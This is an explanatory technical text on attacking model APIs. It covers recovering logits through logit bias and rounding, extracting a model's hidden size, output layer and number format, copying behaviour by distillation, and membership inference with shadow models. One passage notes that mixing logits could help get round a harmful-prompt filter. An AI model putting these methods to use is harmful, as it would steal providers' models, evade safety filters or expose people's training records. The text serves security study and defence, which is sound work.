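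Let $N$ be the sum of all the exponentials and $p$ the probability of $t$ before the bias. The top token's logprob is then

$$y = z_{\text{top}} - \log N$$

The bias multiplies the exponential of $t$ by $1/e$, so the sum changes from $N$ to $N + (1/e - 1)pN$. The new logprob is

$$y' = z_{\text{top}} - \log N - \log\left(1 + (1/e - 1)p\right)$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $y - y' = \log(1 + (1/e - 1)p)$, and therefore

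$$p = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

If $p$ is 0.01, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.99368, so $y - y'$ is about −0.0063. The top token's logprob has risen by about 0.0063, and substituting $y - y'$ into the formula recovers $p = 0.01$.

The method takes one query per token, plus one without bias, but it is imprecise for rare tokens. When $p$ is small, the logprob moves by only about $0.63p$. If the API rounds logprobs to four decimals, the difference between two of them can be wrong by 0.0001, which causes an error of about 0.00016 in $p$. The average probability in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is 0.00001, so the method can't recover the probabilities of most tokens from the rounded values.

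With five reported logprobs, a caller can do better by giving four tokens a large bias $B$ that lifts them into the list next to the unbiased leader. All five logprobs contain the same normalising term, which cancels when the caller compares them:

$$z_{\text{leader}} - z_i = y_{\text{leader}} - y_i + B$$

Carlini and colleagues compared the methods by the average number of bits on which the recovered logits agreed with the true ones.

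| What the API reports | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs | Lift four tokens into the list | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| One logprob | Lower one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Token only | Search one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Token only | Search many tokens, using midpoints | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Token only | Search many tokens, with balanced chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

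The best token-only method recovered logits far more precisely than the one-logprob method, using less than four times as many queries. Removing logprobs while leaving logit bias in place therefore increases the number of queries needed to recover the distribution but doesn't prevent its recovery.

### Counting sampled answers

Counting sampled answers doesn't require logit bias, but it is expensive. If a token has probability $p$, then the typical relative error after $n$ samples is

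$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 samples. The estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time, and getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly 400,000 samples. A probability of one in a million needs a thousand times as many. Bias search handles rare tokens much better, because reducing a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles its logit gap from the top token, from about 7 to about 14. Morris and colleagues found in a simulated API that their search extracted useful distributions with fewer queries than sampling.

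Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the number of samples needed to estimate the carrot's probability relative to BMW's to within 10% from about 112,000 to 16,000. The second figure allows for the doubling of relative error when the estimate is converted back to temperature 1. The reduction is less certain with a large vocabulary, where a higher temperature also spreads probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens.

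If the interface also allows logit bias, returning only sampled tokens does little to hide the probabilities of rare ones. A caller can raise a token's logit until the token appears about half the time, count its appearances, and correct for the known bias. About 400 samples at that setting give the token's original odds to within 10%, however small they were.

Some purposes require only a rough ranking. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether one model derives from another, which depends only on which passages are more predictable to the model. In an experiment with the language model OLMo-7B, estimates of the next token's probability from a single sample had a correlation of 0.71 with the real values. The correlation rose to 0.85 with four samples and 0.92 with sixteen. Single samples still gave a p-value of 0.00016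 because the test combined three million passages. A provider who relies on the high cost of sampling should consider whether a caller needs one exact distribution or only weak evidence from many distributions.

### How rounding exposes the additive constant

None of these methods recovers the additive constant that softmax removes. In exact arithmetic, logit bias can't reveal it either, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which token ranks first under any bias. In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed that logit bias can reveal the constant when a computer rounds the sum of logit and bias.

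A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the step between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. Just below 32 the step is $2^{-19}$, and just above it is $2^{-18}$. A tiny addition can survive on one side of 32 and vanish on the other. Chen and Gong give the example of two pairs of logits, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875), which differ by a constant 0.125 and have identical probabilities. The caller adds 2 to the leader and $4 + 3\cdot2^{-21}$ to the runner-up:

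| | Logits 30 and 28 | Logits 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader after bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Runner-up after bias, exact | $32 + 3\cdot2^{-21}$ | $31.875 + 3\cdot2^{-21}$ |
| Runner-up after bias, rounded | 32 | $31.875 + 2^{-19}$ |
| Reply | Leader, if it wins ties | Runner-up |

To recover an unknown logit, the caller first finds the gap between two tokens' logits and which token wins ties. The caller then adds biases that bring the two logits level near a power of two, with a tiny extra amount on one of them. The reply shows whether the extra amount survived rounding, which helps locate the original logit. A binary search over such tests finds the logit exactly. For positive logits, this takes at most 52 queries, including two to select the tokens.

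The limit holds only if the logits stay the same from query to query and the caller knows their approximate range. The server must also add each bias in a single rounded step, always pick the highest result, and break ties consistently. The model doesn't have to compute in 32 bits. When four models produced logits in a coarser 16-bit format and the server still added biases in 32 bits, callers who knew the format needed only 11 to 15 queries after choosing the tokens, because there were fewer possible values to distinguish.

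Chen and Gong tested the method on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for serving language models. A version that assumed a single range for the logits gave the right answer in 301 of 384 cases and a wrong answer in the rest. A second version tried two ranges and switched to other tokens when the results were inconsistent. With a small Qwen3 model, it recovered the exact logits for all 128 inputs on each program, using an average of about 118 calls. Chen and Gong ran the servers themselves, so the tests show that common software has the weakness, but not how many commercial services do.

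Within a prediction, every logit differs from its log-probability by the same constant, so recovering one logit is enough to determine it. The constant matters little for a single prediction, but constants from many predictions can be used to recover a part of the output layer that cannot be recovered from probabilities alone.

The remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all the logits before adding the bias. Both pairs in the example then become (0, −2), and no later query can distinguish them. Softmax programs often subtract the maximum to avoid overflow, but doing so after adding the bias is too late, because the rounding has already happened. Chen and Gong compared replies for logits that differed only by a constant and found 2,578 disagreements in 38,968 comparisons. Subtracting before adding the bias removed all of them, while subtracting afterwards removed none.

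Subtracting first didn't change the chosen token for any of 9,216 random combinations of biases, but it changed 369 of 3,168 choices when the biases brought two tokens almost exactly level. It can also alter the effect of a penalty for repeated tokens if the server applies that penalty afterward. Subtracting first protects only the constant, so a caller can still find every gap.

### What stops each method

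The searches, the one-logprob formula and the rounding attack all stop working if the API doesn't let callers set logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no other way to recover full outputs. Callers can still estimate probabilities by sampling, unless the API always returns the most probable token. Morris and colleagues recommend text-only output at temperature zero as the only foolproof protection for prompts, but this works only if callers also can't set logit bias, because their own search uses logit bias at temperature zero.

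The formula fails if the interface reports logprobs from before the bias is applied, because $y$ and $y'$ are then equal. An answer on vLLM's user forum, *How to get probs directly*, describes this behaviour in vLLM V1, and OpenAI made a similar change after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack. The search still works because the bias still affects which token is selected, and the reported logprob can still be used to convert each gap into a probability.

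Unstable arithmetic is mainly a problem for the rounding attack, which depends on the last digits of a logit. Chen and Gong tested two small models and found that changing how many requests the server processed together changed the recovered logits for 15 of 16 inputs. Each result was correct for its own setting, and the selected logits changed by at most five of the smallest possible steps, far too little to matter for estimating probabilities.

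Repeating questions can correct for random errors in the replies. When Chen and Gong simulated a 10% error rate, asking each question once recovered only 17 of 2,520 cases. Repeating each question until the evidence was clear recovered 2,502, with about five times as many replies. This works only if the errors are independent and the underlying logits stay fixed. Finlayson and colleagues dealt with a different instability in OpenAI's API, which seemed to alternate between several slightly different distributions. They used the gap between two unbiased tokens to recognise which distribution a reply came from. With four distributions, they estimated that this would raise the number of calls from 25,000 to 133,000.

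A limit on queries per prompt can prevent a caller from recovering the full vector, but it has to apply across accounts, or the caller can split the queries among several. That requires the provider to track and pool users' queries, which Carlini and colleagues consider a privacy risk.

### Classifying an interface by its effective exposure

The *effective exposure level* of an interface is the most informative level that a caller can reconstruct, at a stated precision and within a stated number of queries. The assessor can begin with two experiments. Sending the same biased query repeatedly shows whether the replies are stable. Lowering a likely runner-up by 1 and watching the leader's logprob shows whether the API calculates logprobs before or after the bias. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the measured rates then give roughly the following costs:

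| What the interface offers | Effective level | Queries for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and five logprobs, calculated after bias | Full vector | 25,000 |
| Logit bias and one logprob, calculated after bias | Full vector, with rare tokens imprecise | 100,000 |
| Logit bias and one logprob, calculated before bias | Full vector | 370,000 |
| Logit bias and the most probable token | Full vector, and raw logits on some servers | 370,000, plus about 120 for the constant |
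| Sampled token without logit bias | Probabilities of common answers | 100,000 for a probability of 0.001 |
| Most probable token without logit bias | Chosen token alone | 1 |

The classification of an interface can depend on how many tokens matter. Under a limit of 1,000 queries per prompt, a caller who can set logit biases but can't see logprobs could recover about 270 logits, at 3.7 queries each. That is a tiny part of a language model's vocabulary, but it covers every answer of a model that sorts complaints into twenty categories. For that use, the provider should classify the interface as returning the full vector.

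## Recovering a model's weights, size and number format

A model calculates every probability it returns from its weights, so each probability gives the caller an equation that the weights must satisfy. If the model is simple enough, the caller can solve these equations for every weight. In a large language model, the same approach reveals the hidden dimension and most of the output layer, but the layers underneath are much harder to recover.

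### Solving for every weight of a simple model

*Logistic regression* is a basic method for choosing between two classes. It multiplies each of $m$ input features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the total into a probability $p$. Undoing the conversion gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_mx_m + \beta$$

The left side is the log-odds of the class. $m+1$ independent queries are enough to find all the weights and $\beta$, as with the linear classifier that Ojha and colleagues used to explain what students inherit.

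Three replies are enough to recover a logistic regression model with two features, because it has only three parameters, two weights and an intercept $\beta$. If the model returns a probability of 0.269 for the input (0, 0), the log-odds are −1, so $\beta$ is −1. If it returns 0.731 for (1, 0), the log-odds are 1, and subtracting $\beta$ gives a weight of 2 for the first feature. If it returns 0.119 for (0, 1), the log-odds are −2, so the weight of the second feature is −1.

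Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions in this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same class as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, a copy cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on a great deal of data can still take few queries to copy. The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own account on Amazon's prediction service, where copying a classifier for handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

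With more than two classes, each reply gives several equations, but they are no longer linear in the weights. The caller has to solve them by numerical optimisation, much as in ordinary training. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on models with five classes:

| Model | Unknown parameters | Queries | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.75% |
| Softmax regression | 530 | 530 | 100% |
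| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 1,112 | 94.32% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.82% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.99% |

The neural network needed more queries per parameter, and its optimisation can settle on a model that only approximates the original.

Precise scores can help a caller copy a model even when there is no equation to solve. A *decision tree* passes each input through a series of tests until it reaches an endpoint, and all inputs at the same endpoint get the same confidence value. If the values are distinct, each one identifies its endpoint. A caller can then find the tests by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the value changes. On the BigML service, this took 1,150 queries for a tree that assessed credit applicants, and the copy matched the original on all tested inputs.

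Extracting a model takes longer when the API returns only labels, because the caller has to search for inputs close to the boundary between the classes. In the two-feature example, doubling both weights and the constant would change the probabilities but none of the labels, so labels alone can't reveal the scale of the weights. The caller can still use them to build a copy that assigns the same classes. Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for multiclass regressions and neural networks they needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used probabilities.

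### Why a language model's outputs reveal its width

A large language model has billions of weights in many non-linear layers, so solving for all of them this way is hopeless. Its last step, however, is linear. The output layer $W$ has one row per token and one column per hidden dimension, and it multiplies the hidden vector $h$ to give the logits:

$$z = Wh = h_1\,(\text{column }1) + \dots + h_d\,(\text{column }d)$$

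For every prompt, the logits are a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns, so even a list of 100,000 logits can vary in at most $d$ independent directions.

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and two hidden dimensions, and the rows of its output layer are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce these logits:

| Hidden vector | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
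| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last row of logits is 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. For token D, 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1. A caller can discover this relation from the logits alone. Further prompts would also give rows that are weighted sums of the first two, so the caller can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

The *rank* of a table of numbers is the number of independent rows or columns it has. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the rank by measuring how strongly the table varies in each of a set of perpendicular directions. These measurements are called *singular values*. For the toy model, they are 7.60, 3.21 and 0. Two are above zero, so the rank is 2. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into small positive numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between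 one singular value and the next.

They tested this on six models with public weights. With Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 hidden dimensions, each new prompt raised the rank until there were about 2,048 prompts, after which the rank stopped rising. The estimate was within one of the true size for five models, including one with 8,192 dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because about a dozen of that model's dimensions vary so little that they disappear at normal numerical precision. The method measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which may be fewer than it has.

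Finding only the hidden size takes far fewer logits than recovering the whole layer, because the caller needs logits for slightly more tokens than there are hidden dimensions instead of for the full vocabulary. With 4,096 dimensions and a 100,000-token vocabulary, the caller needs about 17 million logits instead of 410 million.

### What the recovered layer leaves out

APIs return logprobs, which differ from the logits by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. For the three toy prompts, the constants are about 3.44, 5.42 and 1.92. As a result, 0.6 times the first list of logprobs minus 0.2 times the second differs from the third list by 0.94 for every token. The logprobs have rank 3 because they vary in an extra direction, in which the values for all tokens rise or fall together. A caller who overlooked this would overestimate the model's size by one.

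The caller can fix this by centring each list, which means subtracting the list's average from every entry. The lists become (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), (−0.25, −2.25, 0.75, 1.75) and (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −1.25), and the original relation holds again. Finlayson and colleagues use centred values for this reason.

But centring also subtracts the average row of the output layer, here (1, 0.25), from every row, and no set of probabilities determines that average. Chen and Gong's rounding attack can supply it. Each additive constant gives one equation in that row's entries, so constants from two suitable prompts would complete the toy layer.

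Even raw logits don't determine the output layer completely. If someone doubled the first column of the toy layer and halved the first entry of every hidden vector, the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$$

The caller therefore recovers $WG$ for some unknown matrix $G$. Mathematicians call this recovery up to a *change of basis*. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 4,096 dimensions, the layer $W$ contains 131 million numbers and $G$ contains 16.8 million.

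A caller can reduce this ambiguity in principle. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length shortly before the output layer, which places it on a sphere, and the output layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Khilar (*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, 2026) fitted this ellipsoid for a toy model with 64 dimensions and recovered the layer almost perfectly except for an unknown rotation, which leaves about half as many numbers undetermined as before. But at 4,096 dimensions the ellipsoid has about 8.4 million unknowns, and each prompt gives only one equation. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient method for models of realistic size.

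The rotation cannot be determined from outputs alone. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the common transformer designs, rotating the internal vectors and adjusting the other layers to match produces a different model with identical outputs. They mention that the number format might make it possible to find the rotation, because providers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits each, and a rotated layer would almost never fit that format. Finding the rotation that does fit is a very hard computational problem in general, although particular cases may be easier.

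### Measurements on commercial models

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues applied their method to five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They obtained the logits by combining logit bias with top-five logprobs.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
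| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. The researchers extracted the whole output layer only from ada and babbage. They checked the recovered weights by finding the change of basis that brought them closest to the true ones and measuring the remaining difference. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on public models.

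Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden size for less than $1,000. Their procedure adds prompts until the rank falls 100 short of the number of prompts, which shows that new prompts have stopped adding directions. The singular values dropped sharply at about 4,096, a size that several public models share. Outsiders can't compare this estimate with the one from Carlini and colleagues, because OpenAI asked them to withhold their figure. The estimate of 4,096 is credible because the same method gave the right size for models with known dimensions, but unlike the withheld figure, it hasn't been directly confirmed.

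The outputs can also indicate which type of layer rescales the model's hidden vector. One common design, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's average, which removes one direction of variation, and then usually adds a fixed vector that hides the missing direction. The main alternative, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the average. Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average output over all prompts to cancel the fixed vector. The rank of the outputs then dropped by one for models with LayerNorm and stayed the same for models with RMSNorm. It dropped for ada and babbage, which suggests that they use LayerNorm.

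A model's width often goes together with its total size, so it gives competitors a useful hint about the size, which providers like to keep secret. The output layer itself is a small part of the model, with about 2% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, though they suggest that it could help with other attacks.

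### Inferring the number format

A model may compute its logits in the standard 32-bit format, FP32, or in a coarser one. BF16 uses 16 bits and can represent at most 65,536 values, and FP8 uses 8 bits. Coarser formats take less compute, so someone who identifies the format learns something about how the provider runs its model.

APIs usually report logprobs in FP32, whatever format the model uses internally. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., ICLR 2026) shows how to infer the format of the logits from these logprobs. If the logits were in BF16, there must be a constant that can be added to all the logprobs from one prediction to give BF16 values.

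The blog post *precision extraction* gives an example with five tokens. The first three logprobs are −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806, which look like arbitrary decimals. Adding 3.137399 turns them into 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594. These are 17/8, 49/64 and, after correcting for rounding, 79/256, all of which BF16 can represent. Adding the same number to the other two logprobs also gives BF16 values.

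To find such a constant, the program tries every value that the first logit could have in a given format. Each value implies a constant, which the program adds to the remaining logprobs to check whether they also fit the format. It starts with the coarsest format and stops at the first one that works. A random BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the coarser of two FP8 formats, so twenty logprobs are extremely unlikely to fit it by accident.

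The search can identify the format without determining the constant. In the five-token example, lowering every recovered logit by 1 gives another set of valid BF16 numbers, so the caller knows that the logits were in BF16 but not which set is correct.

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 prompts to each of ten commercial models and asked for 20 logprobs per prompt:

| Inferred format | Models | Share of prompts that gave this result |
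|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1-nano | 98% |

Neither company has confirmed these results. The BF16 findings deserve more confidence than the FP32 ones because twenty logprobs are very unlikely to fit BF16 by coincidence, while the program reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. That can also happen if the server scales the logits or applies a penalty in 32-bit arithmetic before softmax. The method can also confuse very coarse formats with each other. In a test with simulated formats, it mistook the finer of the two FP8 formats for the coarser one in 11% of cases.

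A detected number format applies only to the logits, since a model can use different formats in different layers. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor and note that the frontier models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had stopped exposing logprobs by publication. The method may be most useful to customers, who could use it to notice that a provider has switched to a cheaper format.

### Below the output layer

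The rank calculation relies on the output layer being linear, so it doesn't extend to the nonlinear layers below. Earlier attacks had recovered all the weights of small networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the positions of the creases reveal the weights. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons these attacks don't carry over to commercial language models. The attacks require numerical inputs that the caller can adjust by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models are also far larger, use smoother functions than ReLU, contain components the attacks can't handle, and return outputs of limited precision.

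Research from 2026 removes some of these obstacles, mostly by changing the conditions. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked smooth layers in small image transformers. They changed the input slightly in many directions and measured how the output curved, instead of looking for creases. Each hidden unit in the layer contributes to the curvature in a way that depends on the direction of its input weights. By separating these contributions, they closely recovered 86.7% of the directions for one common smooth function and 91.1% for another. They then fitted the layer's remaining weights and replaced the original layer with the copy. The resulting classifier gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images.

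This took 8,193 queries for the directions and more for the remaining weights, but the caller had to send numerical vectors directly to one internal layer and read its raw output, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that this access could be possible when different parties run different parts of a model. Finding the directions takes $2d^2 + 1$ queries for a layer whose input has $d$ numbers, so an input of 4,096 numbers instead of 64 would require about 34 million.

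Other work is theoretical or concerns different kinds of access. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses, in a simplified setting, how to recover the weights of attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. The paper claims no immediate practical implications. A follow-up, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), studies attention with several parallel units, as real transformers have. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continues the attempt to recover parameters from class labels alone. None of these papers recovers the internal weights of a commercial language model through its normal interface.

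Khilar argues that the obstacle is partly missing information. His example is a toy layer whose inputs vary in only 8 of 64 possible directions. Weights that respond only to the other 56 directions never affect the output, so 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one weight matrix could be different without changing it. That count depends on his choice of inputs, and he leaves a proof for realistic models to future work. The missing information would also do little to protect a provider from imitation, because a competitor can use any set of weights that gives the same output for every prompt the model can receive.

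### Copying the behaviour without the weights

A competitor may therefore do better to copy the model's behaviour and ignore its internals. The usual method is distillation, and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) describes how to use it to copy image classifiers without access to their training images. Centring was important here too. When the student was trained on the target's plain log-probabilities, its accuracy never exceeded 75%. Subtracting the average log-probability for each image recovered the target's logits almost exactly, because their true average was close to zero. The student learned better from these recovered logits, although they contained no information that wasn't already in the probabilities.

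Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extend the rank argument from single predictions to whole texts in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They arrange a language model's logits in a large table, with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the token's centred logit after that beginning and continuation.

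If the continuation is empty, the output layer limits the table's rank to the hidden dimension. For longer continuations, this limit applies to each one separately, so a table for 1,000 continuations could have a rank up to 1,000 times as high. Golowich and colleagues still found that tables of much lower rank approximate the real ones. They tested open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, using up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations.

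The singular values declined roughly as a power of their position in the list:

$$\sigma_i \approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$$

An approximation of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. If $\alpha$ is above ½, that sum stays finite however large the table becomes, so a fixed rank can achieve a given relative accuracy for tables of any size. If $\alpha$ is below ½, the rank needed grows with the table. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and slightly above ½ for most of the tables. It was 0.374 for an untrained OLMo model, so the low rank must come from training rather than the architecture.

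A caller can therefore approximate a model's response to one prompt by mixing its logits for other prompts. Golowich and colleagues did this for 50 target prompts, generating 15 tokens at a time. The text usually reflected the content of the target prompt, even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense. The researchers suggest that this could help someone get around a filter for harmful prompts. But to find the right mixture, they had to send the model the target prompt with other continuations, so a filter could still catch it. They think a different model might supply the mixture, but they didn't test this.

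*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, proves that low rank makes a model learnable. Its algorithm chooses a limited set of beginnings and expresses the logits for any other beginning as a mixture of the logits for these. It then tests the mixtures on sampled continuations. When a mixture fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the error and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction of variation, and a table of low rank has only a few of those, so the process must end. The resulting program generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the original model, and the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

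Learning a model from ordinary text samples would not always work. Some models of rank 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity, in which the learner must work out which of many bits determine an answer that is sometimes wrong. Computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve it from random examples. But a learner who can choose the prompts can solve it by changing one bit at a time, even if the model returns only sampled answers. So the example doesn't imply that hiding the logits would protect a model.

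The proof is still far from showing how to copy a frontier model, partly because it requires a much better approximation than the experiments found. The error has to shrink as $1/d^C$ for some large constant $C$, where $d$ now stands for the rank of the approximation. For OLMo2-1b, a model with a billion parameters, the error shrank roughly as $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by only 37%, and halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about a thousand.

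The number of queries is an even bigger problem. For texts of $T$ tokens, a vocabulary of size $V$ and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the bound in the proof is proportional to

$$\frac{T^{13}\,d^4\,V}{\varepsilon^4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, that comes to about $10^{47}$. This is an upper limit that made the proof work, and a practical algorithm might need far fewer queries. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but clumsy text, such as a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". For now, a competitor who wants a useful copy of a large model would get further by distilling its replies, which comes with no such guarantee but is possible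 with text alone.

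## Testing for training data and recovering it

A model usually gives the right answer a higher probability on examples from its training set than on similar examples that weren't in it. An outsider can use this difference to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, and membership alone can be sensitive. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients react to a drug. Anyone who finds out that a person's record was in its training data also learns that the person has cancer.

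### Comparing models that did and did not see the record

Membership inference against machine-learning models goes back to *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), by Shokri, Stronati and colleagues. They trained *shadow models* on similar data to imitate the model under test. They knew which records each shadow model was trained on, so they could label its outputs as coming from members or non-members of the training set. They then used these labelled outputs to train a classifier that tells the two apart from the full list of class probabilities.

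Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, came surprisingly close to the same accuracy with a much simpler test. They called a record a member if the model's *loss* on it, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, fell below a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't account for some records being easier to classify than others. Almost any classifier will recognise a clear photograph of a car, even one it never trained on, so a high probability for a blurred or mislabelled picture is much better evidence of membership.

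The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for this by judging each record against its own history. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it, and it has become the standard test for attackers who can afford many shadow models. It has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random halves of the available data, so that about half of them have seen the record and half haven't.
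2. Take the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's correct class, and convert it into the score $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that saw the record and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. Query the model under test, compute its score, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

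The conversion in the second step matters because probabilities crowd together near 1 and don't follow a bell curve, while their log-odds roughly do.

Suppose that the scores for a photograph average 6 among models that trained on it and 3 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model under test gives the correct class a probability of 0.995, which is a score of $\log(0.995/0.005) \approx 5.29$. The likelihood ratio is then

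$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(5.29-6)^2/2}}{e^{-(5.29-3)^2/2}} \approx \frac{0.779}{0.072} \approx 11$$

The score is about eleven times as likely if the photograph was in the training set as if it was not. For an easier photograph, with averages of 6 and 5.5, the same probability of 0.995 would give a ratio of about 0.8, which is slight evidence that the photograph was not in the training set.

The attacker needs a threshold to decide from the ratio whether an example was in the training data. If the attacker can wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, the score in the first example has to exceed 6.09, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9977 and a ratio of about 118. The photograph with a ratio of 11 falls below this threshold. About 46% of models trained on that photograph would produce a high enough score.

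Carlini, Chien and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. A model for CIFAR-10 took six minutes to train, so training all 256 would take about 26 hours on one machine. The same models can then be used to test every record in the collection. They also queried each image in mirrored and slightly shifted versions, since the model might have seen those in training. Using 18 versions instead of one raised the share of CIFAR-10 members they identified from 5.6% to 8.4%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An offline variant trains only models that haven't seen the record and measures how unusual the observed score would be for them. With the same number of shadow models, it identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

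The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' data didn't overlap with the real training set. It worked less well when that data came from a different source or the attacker guessed wrongly how the provider had altered images during training.

### Few false accusations, or a good average

Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue that average accuracy is a poor measure of a privacy attack. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody, but only the first exposes someone. They therefore report the share of training-set members that an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

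The choice of measure changed the ranking of earlier attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) introduced one of these, which used the *entropy* of the class probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The table compares four attacks on image classifiers, all re-run by Carlini, Chien and colleagues. "Members found" is the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

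| Attack | Output it relies on | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss threshold | Target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained classifier | All classes | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Entropy, with thresholds for each class | All classes | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
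| LiRA | Target | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The loss threshold was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss, where its predictions should be most reliable, even though its performance looks respectable on average. It was much better at identifying non-members, because a model rarely has a high loss on an image it trained on.

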